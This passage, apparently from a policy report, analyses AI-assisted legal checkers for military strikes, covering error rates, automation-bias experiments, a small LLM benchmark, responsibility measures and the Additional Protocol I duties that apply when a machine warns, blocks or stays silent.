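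In the formula, *H* covers deaths, injuries and damaged homes, while *A* might be a destroyed radar or a delay to an enemy advance. These have no common unit, so someone has to choose *k*. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who has studied how experts make this judgement, says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can say what this coefficient should be. Calculating *H* also requires several choices. A report discussed in *Joint Symposium*, a series on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, separates three questions: which kinds of harm count, how much weight each should have, and when the total is excessive.

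Both quantities are also forecasts of events that may not happen. If there is a 10% chance that a bus carrying 30 people will be on a bridge, the expected number of deaths from attacking the bridge is three, although the actual number will probably be either zero or close to 30. The law does not specify whether a commander should treat this risk the same as three certain deaths.

The advantage depends on the commander's plan as well. Destroying the bridge may be very valuable if an enemy column has to cross it tonight, but nearly worthless if the column can ford the river two kilometres away. If the strike is one of five meant to isolate a garrison, its value also depends on whether the other four succeed. A drone's camera would record the same bridge in every case. The commander could enter a value for the advantage, but the machine would then be checking the commander's decision against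 the commander's own estimate.

### Estimating harm and judging it excessive

Software can help much more with estimating *H*, because people can later check the estimates. Suppose a program gives each of 500 strikes a 10% chance of killing at least one civilian. If the estimates are accurate, about 50 of the strikes will do so. If 120 do, the program is badly underestimating the danger, and engineers can correct it. This check requires an honest count after the attacks, which may be hard to get. Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days of the Iran war, and describe a gap between the harm on the ground and the harm the Pentagon acknowledges.

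No later observation can show whether three civilian deaths were too many for an attack on a bridge. The only available standard is what competent people would have decided, and they often disagree. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) asked legal and moral experts from 11 countries, American and Israeli military officers, and ordinary Americans how many civilian casualties would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants were 289 academics, 234 officers and 960 citizens.

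The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but their judgements differed widely. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. A machine trained on the Americans' answers would therefore approve some attacks that many Israeli officers would reject. The philosophical follow-up *In Bello Proportionality* argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer any practical guidance.

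This does not make the judgements arbitrary. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon studied 331 legal experts' views of targeted killings and also found that the experts responded to relevant facts. Experts may thus agree that a change in the facts makes an attack harder to justify while disagreeing about where the limit is. A machine could therefore check whether a commander's decisions are consistent. If a commander refused to risk four civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher yesterday but is willing to risk six for a supply lorry today, the software could display both cases and prompt the commander to explain the difference. This check would not require a value for *k*, but it would not detect a commander who was consistently too willing to risk civilian lives.

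### How language models perform as checkers

Most of these tests measure what a model knows or does, whereas a checker has to judge someone else's plan. Li and colleagues tested this too, but only to find out whether models could mark their main experiment. They compared five models' verdicts on whether a plan was lawful with the consensus of human experts in 27 cases. Each model judged each case once with a checklist written by military lawyers and once without.

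The published percentages imply that 13 of the cases were lawful and 14 unlawful, so readers can work out how many of each the models got wrong.

| Model | False alarms with checklist (of 13) | Misses with checklist (of 14) | False alarms without checklist (of 13) | Misses without checklist (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
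| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The checklist greatly reduced both kinds of error, so military lawyers who want to use such models should probably write detailed questions instead of asking whether an attack is lawful. But a checklist for proportionality includes its writers' view of how much harm is acceptable, so a model that follows it well is applying their judgement. Other experts might have written a different list.

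The sample is also very small. A model that wrongly flags 20% of lawful attacks would have about a one in 18 chance of making no mistakes on 13 of them. Half of the cases were unlawful, which is probably a far higher proportion than in the work of a professional targeting staff.

### How many warnings would be right

A checker's usefulness depends heavily on the share of proposed strikes that are unlawful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed strikes are unlawful, twice as many as in the earlier example that compared warnings with blocks. A checker with the same error rates as in that example catches 90% of unlawful strikes and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones, so it gives 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Only 27% of its 67 warnings are right, and it misses two unlawful strikes.

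If a share *p* of strikes is unlawful, and the checker catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of lawful strikes, then the share of its warnings that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table below applies this formula to some other cases, with rounded numbers. The last two rows use the error rates from the small test by Li and colleagues.

| Checker | Unlawful strikes per 1,000 | Warnings | Share of warnings that are right | Unlawful strikes missed |
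|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 | 67 | 27% | 2 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 20 | 28 | 65% | 2 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 2 | 52 | 3% | Fewer than 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro with checklist | 20 | 94 | 20% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without checklist | 20 | 165 | 9% | 6 |

Reducing false flags from 5% to 1% more than doubles the share of warnings that are right, but doesn't catch any more unlawful strikes. The third row shows that if staff become more careful and propose only two unlawful strikes instead of 20, nearly all the warnings will be false, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

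These numbers are realistic in scale. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits its AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS, says that Maven helped increase the number of targets struck in a day tenfold. Woodcock and Dorsey mention a Pentagon ambition of up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that speed, the checker in the first row would issue more than one warning a minute.

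In the first case, a block that nobody could lift would stop 18 unlawful strikes and cancel 49 lawful ones. It would be worthwhile only if preventing one unlawful strike mattered more than losing about 2.7 lawful ones. Many people would accept that loss for planned strikes on buildings, but not for strikes on artillery that is shelling a town. If the machine wrongly flagged 1% of lawful strikes, the block would cancel about one lawful strike for every two unlawful ones it stopped, which is much easier to defend.

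This supports letting the checker block strikes on the basis of narrow checks that raise very few false flags, such as a match with an up-to-date list of hospitals, and having it only warn when the rules are vaguer. The absence of a warning is also useful evidence that a strike is lawful, but not proof. In the first case, 2 of the 933 strikes without a warning are unlawful, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all proposed strikes. Those two will tend to be the hardest to recognise, such as an attack on an unmarked school that the database lists as a depot.

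The 90% catch rate may also be too optimistic. If staff have already removed every strike on a well-known hospital, the only unlawful strikes that reach the checker will be ones people failed to notice. A checker that relies on the same records may miss most of those.

### A field test that would settle the question

No single score could show that a checker is reliable. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for particular tasks, conditions and users. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, unless a trained marine keeps it clean. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source, may work as its designers intended and still hit a civilian transmitter. Shoker and Dorsey similarly want states to test the whole system, including the data, the screens, the operators and the time pressure, before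 they use it in war.

A good test could run the checker during real operations. The checker would assess every proposed strike using the records that staff have, including the outdated ones. Nobody would see its results until later, so staff would decide as they do now. Testers would then compare its errors with those of the staff, separately for each legal task and each type of terrain.

Real operations alone would take too long to produce enough unlawful proposals for testing. To measure a catch rate of around 90% to within five percentage points, testers would need about 140 unlawful proposals. If 2% of proposals are unlawful, they would have to collect about 7,000 to get that many. Testers could speed this up by running exercises that deliberately include unlawful proposals and have an opposing team move hospitals, fake emblems and hide fighters among civilians. They would then have to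 recalculate the share of warnings that are correct, because unlawful proposals are much rarer in real operations. They would also need about 1,500 lawful proposals to measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

Each test case would need two labels, one for the facts and one for the law. Suppose staff carefully check a building and reasonably conclude that it is an arms depot, but it is really a school. Their proposal to bomb it may be lawful given what they could have known, yet a good checker should still flag it. In another case, staff might attack a real depot without trying to verify it. No protected person is in danger, but the staff have failed to take the precautions that the law requires. A test with only one label per case would treat one of these two wrongly.

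Investigators could establish the facts of an attack afterwards from visits, witnesses and better images, or know them in advance in an exercise. To decide whether the attack was lawful, a panel of perhaps seven military and humanitarian lawyers from different countries could study the information that was reasonably available at the time. The lawyers should not know what the checker concluded or how many people died, because knowing the outcome could bias their judgement. International Law Reporter (2019), a blog that announces new research, describes an experiment by Broude and Levy that tested for this outcome bias in laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience.

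The lawyers would judge distinction, precautions and proportionality separately. A strike would count as unlawful if at least six of the seven found that it broke one of these rules, and as lawful if at least six found that it broke none. The rest would count as disputed, and testers would report them separately instead of forcing a majority verdict. If most of the proportionality cases were disputed, the test could still measure how accurately the machine had predicted the number of civilian casualties.

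## How people respond to machine warnings and refusals

Even a very accurate checker will protect few civilians if officers dismiss its warnings or stop looking for problems themselves. Researchers call the first tendency algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it is right. The second is part of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice, or assume all is well when it gives no warning, without enough checking.

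Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. If the machine can only warn about attacks or block them, a commission error prevents a lawful strike. An omission error is usually worse for civilians, because the officer approves an unlawful strike that the machine missed.

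People can also learn to ignore a machine's warnings, which is known as alarm fatigue. Hospital monitors sound needlessly so often that staff may silence them without looking at the patient. If only 3% of a checker's warnings are right, as in an earlier example, an officer has about an even chance of getting at least 23 false warnings before the first correct one, and by then may be dismissing them out of habit.

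Making the checker more accurate reduces alarm fatigue but can make automation bias worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a review reporting that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People probably watch a machine more closely once they have seen it fail.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootings

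The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and engage targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An automated decision aid erred, and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

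The crews had the authority to hold fire, but their organisation had taught them to treat the machine's classification as the normal basis for firing, which makes it hard to blame the deaths on one careless operator. They also had little time to decide, because a real missile could have killed them. A separate legal check might have blocked the shots, but only if it had used different evidence, such as flight plans.

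The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A system that blocked firing based on that identification could have saved the passengers, provided the crew did not override it. Always deferring to the machine might therefore have prevented the *Vincennes* shooting, but it would not have prevented the Patriot shootings.

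### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in 2024, used a simplified version of the Patriot crews' task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

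Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But their main measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak may partly reflect people making good use of the advice.

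Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their analysis of errors covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences, the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

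The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public group. The cadets' response is encouraging for armed forces, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference between the groups, partly because the public group took the survey three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

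Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference when people could not check the answer. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

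| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. Some online participants saw a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, and they still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when its answer differed from theirs. An ordinary message on a targeting screen could therefore be as persuasive.

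The participants' behaviour, which Holbrook and colleagues call overtrust, was fairly reasonable given what they knew. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those online thought the robot was better at the task than they were. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told them it was guessing or whether their answers were right. The experiment shows that people who get no feedback may fail to notice that an adviser is worthless. Targeting staff could be in a similar position if nobody tells them what their strikes hit. The Australian cadets who saw Athena-style labels could at least check them against the clips.

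Bad advice can also keep affecting people after it stops. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments on people who received help from a biased AI system. In the third, participants repeated the system's errors just as often after the researchers removed it, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. Exercises with the machine switched off may therefore not be enough to restore an officer's independent judgement.

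### How often people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures would be very worrying for anyone who relies on warnings if they measured how often people ignored a needed correction.

But they probably include many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet (236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the cadets resisted a correct contradiction about half the time, and the public about four-fifths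 of the time. These rough estimates suggest that rejecting good advice is common even among people who handle bad advice well.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the machine from confidence in their own answers. It also cannot capture alarm fatigue, because participants typically finished the survey in about 12 minutes. An officer who sees fifty false warnings a day for a month may respond very differently. Alarm fatigue may also have affected commanders before the Minab strike, but nobody has published how many warnings they had already seen.

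### Whether people listen to advice against firing

In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to abandon a judgement that someone was an enemy than a judgement that someone was a civilian. Their published estimates imply that the odds of reversing a decision about firing were roughly twice as high when the first judgement was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". This favours machines that advise restraint, because equally persuasive advice will stop an attack more easily than start one. But the participants had no superior demanding results and no enemy shooting at them.

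In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped with intelligence and target validation. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The options ranged from about 6 million soldiers and no civilians dying to about 4 million civilians and no soldiers dying.

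Each cadet chose first alone, then after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and again after it recommended minimising civilian deaths. The first recommendation led 30 cadets (48%) to change their choices, and a robot assistant was about as influential as a human one. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their choices again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice.

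The second change suggests that advice to spare civilians can be very effective, even after advice to sacrifice them. It may also mean that many cadets followed the most recent advice, or did what they guessed the researchers wanted. If so, a legal warning just before a strike could save lives, but a later message that the target is about to escape could cancel its effect.

None of these experiments tested a block that people could lift, and none measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on how often officers would treat the lack of a warning or block as clearance, which is a serious gap for the debate about Arkin's governor and MinAI.

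### How much the person contributes

An officer can have the final say over every attack and still have little effect on which attacks go ahead. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this effect. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has zero. For a variable *Z*, entropy is

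*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Let *Z* be whether an attack goes ahead and *Y* the machine's classification of the target. When the machine classifies and a person decides, the person's share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is 0 if the classification always predicts the outcome and 1 if it does not help to predict it. In more complex systems, the numerator accounts for everything the machine contributes, including the information it collects and analyses.

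Suppose a machine approves half of all proposed attacks and an officer agrees with it 98% of the time, whether it approves or objects. Half of the attacks go ahead, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty remaining once the machine's answer is known is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits. The officer's share is therefore 14%, even though no attack can go ahead without the officer's approval. At 90% agreement, the share would be 47%.

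The measure can also be applied to the earlier example in which a checker flags 67 of 1,000 proposed strikes.

| How the officer decides | Flagged strikes approved (of 67) | Unflagged strikes refused (of 933) | Officer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the checker | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sometimes approves a flagged strike | 7 | 0 | 10% |
| Also refuses some unflagged strikes | 7 | 47 | 61% |
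| Tosses a coin | About half | About half | 100% |
| Approves everything | 67 | 0 | Undefined, because the outcome never varies |

Reviewing only the warnings gives the officer a small share, because the checker has already decided the other 933 cases. The share rises sharply when the officer also refuses some strikes that the checker passed. Busy staff will be tempted to examine only the flagged strikes, and this is a good argument against letting them do so.

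The coin toss shows the measure's main weakness, which is that independent decisions score well even when they are terrible. The measure also gives the same score to an officer who never looks at the evidence and one who carefully checks each strike and finds that the machine was right. A low share is therefore a reason to investigate how an officer works, but not proof of negligence.

Douer and Meyer's weapon example also rests on generous assumptions. The operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and observes something different from what the machine does. The model leaves out time pressure and describes an average over many decisions rather than blame for one attack. Even so, they conclude that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when that person has major functions, and that policies of keeping humans in the loop are therefore misleading.

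### Time to review an attack

Witnesses made a similar point to Congress on 16 September 2026. Oliverio reports that they warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. They were probably speaking at that afternoon's hearing, listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its witnesses included Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, and the hearing notice cited concern about the erosion of meaningful human control.

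Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision-support software has escaped much of this scrutiny because policymakers assume it preserves human judgement, since it shapes decisions without carrying them out. But the software speeds up decisions and increases their number, which leaves people less time to verify each recommendation.

ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can end up approving the machine's choices without judging them. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not cover urgent defensive systems.

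Five seconds might be enough to notice a bus in front of a target and press a stop button, but not to check whether the target is lawful. Horowitz and Kahn gave their participants 7 or 10 seconds just to compare the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. An officer who has to find out whether a building is still a barracks may need to examine several images and call an analyst.

The number of targets limits how long a person can realistically spend reviewing each one. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. At 20 minutes each, the same list would take 333 hours, or 14 people each reviewing for 24 hours straight. An army that strikes 1,000 targets a day could staff this review, but it would need to train and assign the reviewers before the war.

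More time helps only if the officer can use it to learn something. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol, so looking longer gave them no new evidence. A minimum review time should therefore come with access to the original images and reports.

### Designs that may help

The simplest proposal is to have officers record their own view before they see the machine's. The aircraft, drone and cadet experiments all did this, and it clearly did not stop people from deferring to random advice. The experiments cannot show how much recording a view first helps, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first. The practice would still be worth adopting, because the record would show how often the machine changes an officer's mind and in which direction.

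Holbrook and colleagues mention better evidence for a related approach called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced overtrust in an AI system that helped people plan healthy meals. A designer could delay the advice so that people think first, or show it only when someone asks. A delay would suit a planned strike on a building. Showing legal warnings only on request would work badly, because an officer who suspects nothing will not ask.

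Some research also supports showing people the evidence behind a warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. If a warning says that a target may be a school, a dated photograph of the playground would probably work better than a confident paragraph about why the building is protected, because the officer can judge the photograph directly.

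A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule would be useful if the second source were recent and independent of the first. But people wrote the outdated database entry for the Minab site, so that entry might well have counted as a non-AI source.

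Arkin's responsibility advisor would make officers acknowledge each rule before lifting a block. Requiring a written reason as well should discourage careless overrides and give investigators something to examine. But if only disagreement requires paperwork, a tired officer will find it easier to agree, which would mean accepting more false alarms and, if the system also recommends targets, approving more bad targets. Officers could instead give a short reason for every decision, including decisions to follow the machine, but this would take longer and they might soon start using standard phrases. There is little evidence on whether either requirement improves targeting decisions.

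Planted errors would show whether officers are only copying the machine, which the other methods cannot do. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice. Similarly, a targeting staff could receive invented proposals to bomb a school, with the checker set not to flag them. An officer who catches them is doing more than copying the machine, even if the two agree on every real strike. The proposals would need a technical lock so that nobody could carry them out by mistake.

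Planted errors might also keep people alert, since the review of automation bias found that people made fewer mistakes when a machine's accuracy varied. But too many could destroy trust in good warnings, judging by how the Australian cadets reacted to labels that were wrong half the time. Nobody has established the right number for a targeting staff. A few a week, with feedback soon afterwards, would be a sensible starting point.

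### A trial with serving officers

The existing experiments used students, cadets and members of the public, mostly in short sessions. A better trial would involve officers who already review targets and would last long enough for them to get used to the checker. Each officer might assess 10 realistic proposals a day for 20 working days. Eight of the 200 proposals would be unlawful. The checker would flag four of these and wrongly flag 10 lawful ones.

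The organisers could randomly assign officers to seven groups:

- no machine
- ordinary warnings
- a block that two people can lift
- warnings after officers record their own view
- warnings with the underlying evidence
- warnings with a written reason for every decision
- warnings with extra planted errors and feedback

They should also vary the time limit, for example two minutes for some proposals and 20 for others. Everyone would assess the same core set of proposals, and the organisers would exclude the extra planted errors from the comparison.

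The main result would be the share of the four missed strikes that each group approved. The trial would need about 80 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% between two groups, allowing for some similarity between decisions by the same person. An army could reach the total of 560 officers by running the trial over several staff courses. The organisers would also count how many correct warnings officers ignored and how many lawful strikes they refused, and compare the first week with the last to see whether alarm fatigue had set in.

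Officers with ordinary warnings would probably stop more of the four unlawful strikes that the checker flagged than officers without a machine. If they also approved more of the four that it missed, the organisers could compare the two effects. The organisers would have to adjust the comparison for how often a real checker misses unlawful strikes, since this one would miss half of them by design.

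## What the law requires when a machine warns, blocks or stays silent

An officer who dismisses a correct warning, or approves an unlawful strike because no warning came, may have broken the law. No treaty mentions software that checks whether attacks are lawful. Most of the relevant duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which diplomats wrote in the 1970s for people who worked from maps, photographs and reports.

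### Who has to take precautions

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In the warehouse strike, that phrase covers the commander who approves the attack and the staff who prepare it. Switzerland originally declared that these duties applied only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but withdrew that reservation in 2005.

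The treaty's duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends beyond planners. It applies once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel an attack have this duty. Under that reading, a drone operator with a stop button would have the duty, but an engineer watching the same video at the manufacturer's office would not.

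It is harder to say whether the people who prepare the software are planning or deciding on an attack. A programmer who coded a rule on hospitals five years ago is hardly planning tonight's attack. But an officer who sets the certainty threshold for tonight's mission, or tells a weapon to ignore a red cross at certain coordinates, is making decisions about that attack. The researcher Marta Bo points out in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that military planners can choose which data a targeting platform uses. She argues that failing to ensure the data is recent would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The machine has no duties of its own, because the laws of war bind states and people.

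These requirements extend only to what is "feasible". Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that "feasible" means practicable or possible at the time, given the available information, time and technical means.

### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Germany, Australia, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so the treaty itself did not govern the strike on Minab. But custom, a general practice that states accept as law, also binds states that have not joined. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, treats both the treaty's definition of a military objective and the duties in Article 57 as custom, but adds that in the US view, an attack satisfies the rule of distinction if the attacker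 reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful.

Customary law also makes commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates, a principle that the Protocol sets out in Articles 86 and 87. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law includes the Article 36 duty to review new weapons.

### Breaches by states and crimes by people

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war and may owe compensation for their breaches, even if nobody is guilty of a crime. A criminal court convicts individuals, so it needs proof of what a particular person intended, knew or should have known. The same log of warnings can therefore be strong evidence in one case and weak in another.

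| Rule | Who is responsible | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of the Protocol, or the same rule in custom | The state | Its forces left out a feasible precaution |
| Article 85 of the Protocol, on attacking civilians | The attacker | The person acted "wilfully" |
| Articles 8 and 30 of the Rome Statute, on attacking civilians or civilian objects | The attacker | The person acted with intent and knowledge |
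| Article 86 of the Protocol | A superior | The superior knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it |
| Article 28 of the Rome Statute | A military commander | The commander knew or should have known of crimes by their forces and did not take reasonable steps |
| Article 92 of the US military code, on dereliction of duty | A US service member | The person knew or should have known of a duty, and neglected it |

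Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted "intent and knowledge" in the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, to exclude recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, held in its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo that "wilfully" includes recklessness. Many of the hard cases involving machine warnings would meet the tribunal's standard but not the court's.

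### The machine warns and the commander fires

Suppose a machine warns that a targeted warehouse may now hold patients, and the commander orders the strike anyway. If the building holds only rockets, the target was lawful, but the commander may still have breached Article 57 by skipping a five-minute check. If it holds patients, investigators will examine what the commander knew.

The log can show that a message reached the screen at 14:02, but not that the commander read or believed it. The message's value as proof also depends on how often such messages are right. If only 3% of the checker's warnings are correct, as in an earlier example, a commander who fires after a warning still has good reason to think the target is lawful. But if the message came with a photograph of hospital beds in the yard, taken that morning, and the commander had it open for forty seconds, a court could reasonably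 infer knowledge.

Between these extremes, a warning mostly creates doubt. Article 52 of the Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is not in military use. A vague warning about a school may therefore require the attacker to find out more, even though it proves nothing about criminal knowledge. The commander might meet this duty in ten minutes by checking a recent image, and the log would then be good evidence in the commander's favour.

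Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. A commander who had three hours, received a specific warning and didn't open it would be in a much worse legal position than one who had ten seconds.

The log also matters for more senior officers. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, to act when they learn of one, and to report breaches where necessary. Suppose a general receives a weekly summary showing that one unit has fired after 40 warnings about hospitals, while similar units have done so twice. Under Article 86, the general may be responsible for later crimes by that unit if the summary should have alerted them and they did nothing. In 2001, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the information only has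 to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. Leaving the summaries unread would therefore be a poor defence. However, the general is responsible only if the unit committed crimes, and firing after 40 false alarms would not be criminal.

### The machine is silent and the attack is unlawful

If the checker gives no warning and the bomb kills patients, the main issue is whether the commander reasonably relied on the lack of a warning. That depends on how reliably the checker detects the kind of site that was hit. If tests had shown that it finds 99 of every 100 marked hospitals, and this hospital was marked, the commander had good reason to rely on it. If the patients had moved into an unmarked warehouse the week before, the same test result would offer little reassurance.

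Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, even when a checker gives no warning. In the earlier example of a checker that catches 90% of unlawful strikes, only about 0.2% of the strikes without a warning were unlawful. That low average can mislead commanders, because it does not excuse them from making a quick and useful check of a different source, especially if the checker and the staff both rely on the same database.

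Gbele argues that the duty to verify a target now includes checking the reliability of the software that helped identify it. She says commanders cannot meet this duty just by having a person present if that person's information comes from opaque or poorly validated systems. The principle is sound, but a commander in the field can't audit a model. It would be fairer to expect commanders to know what the software was tested for, how old its data is and which kinds of target it often misses. The state would have to run the tests and give commanders this information.

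This division can leave the state responsible for a breach when no individual committed a crime. Suppose an army tells its officers that a checker detects schools, although nobody has tested it on unmarked ones. An officer who relies on this assurance may be acting reasonably. But the army had time to run the test, so the state would find it much harder to argue that its forces took every feasible precaution.

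### The machine wrongly blocks a lawful attack

The laws of war never require an attack, so wrongly blocking one seldom breaks them. If MinAI cancels a lawful strike on a rocket depot, the enemy has no legal complaint.

A block can breach other duties if people depended on the weapon for protection. Article 58 of the Protocol requires each side, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. If a city's air-defence system wrongly classifies an incoming missile as a passenger aircraft and blocks the shot, the city's government may have failed to protect its people. An occupying army must also, as far as possible, maintain public order and safety. Human rights law can require a state to protect lives too. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had advance information about the attack on the school in Beslan but had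 not done enough to prevent it. These duties require reasonable efforts rather than success. A government could probably defend itself if it had tested the block and trained people to lift it, but would have a weaker case if the block was untested and had no override.

Blocking a strike can also lead to a breach of the law. If a bomb aborts two seconds before impact and lands on the houses across the road, the staff may have failed to take precautions when they chose the failsafe. A commander whose guided bombs keep aborting might switch to unguided artillery, which has no checker. Article 57 requires attackers to choose feasible means that limit civilian harm, so switching weapons to avoid the block could be unlawful even though the original strike would have been lawful.

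Officers who could have lifted a mistaken block may still have to answer to their own army, particularly if soldiers died while the officers hesitated. This could encourage officers to lift blocks too readily, unless the army protects those who reasonably trusted the machine.

### The machine refuses an order

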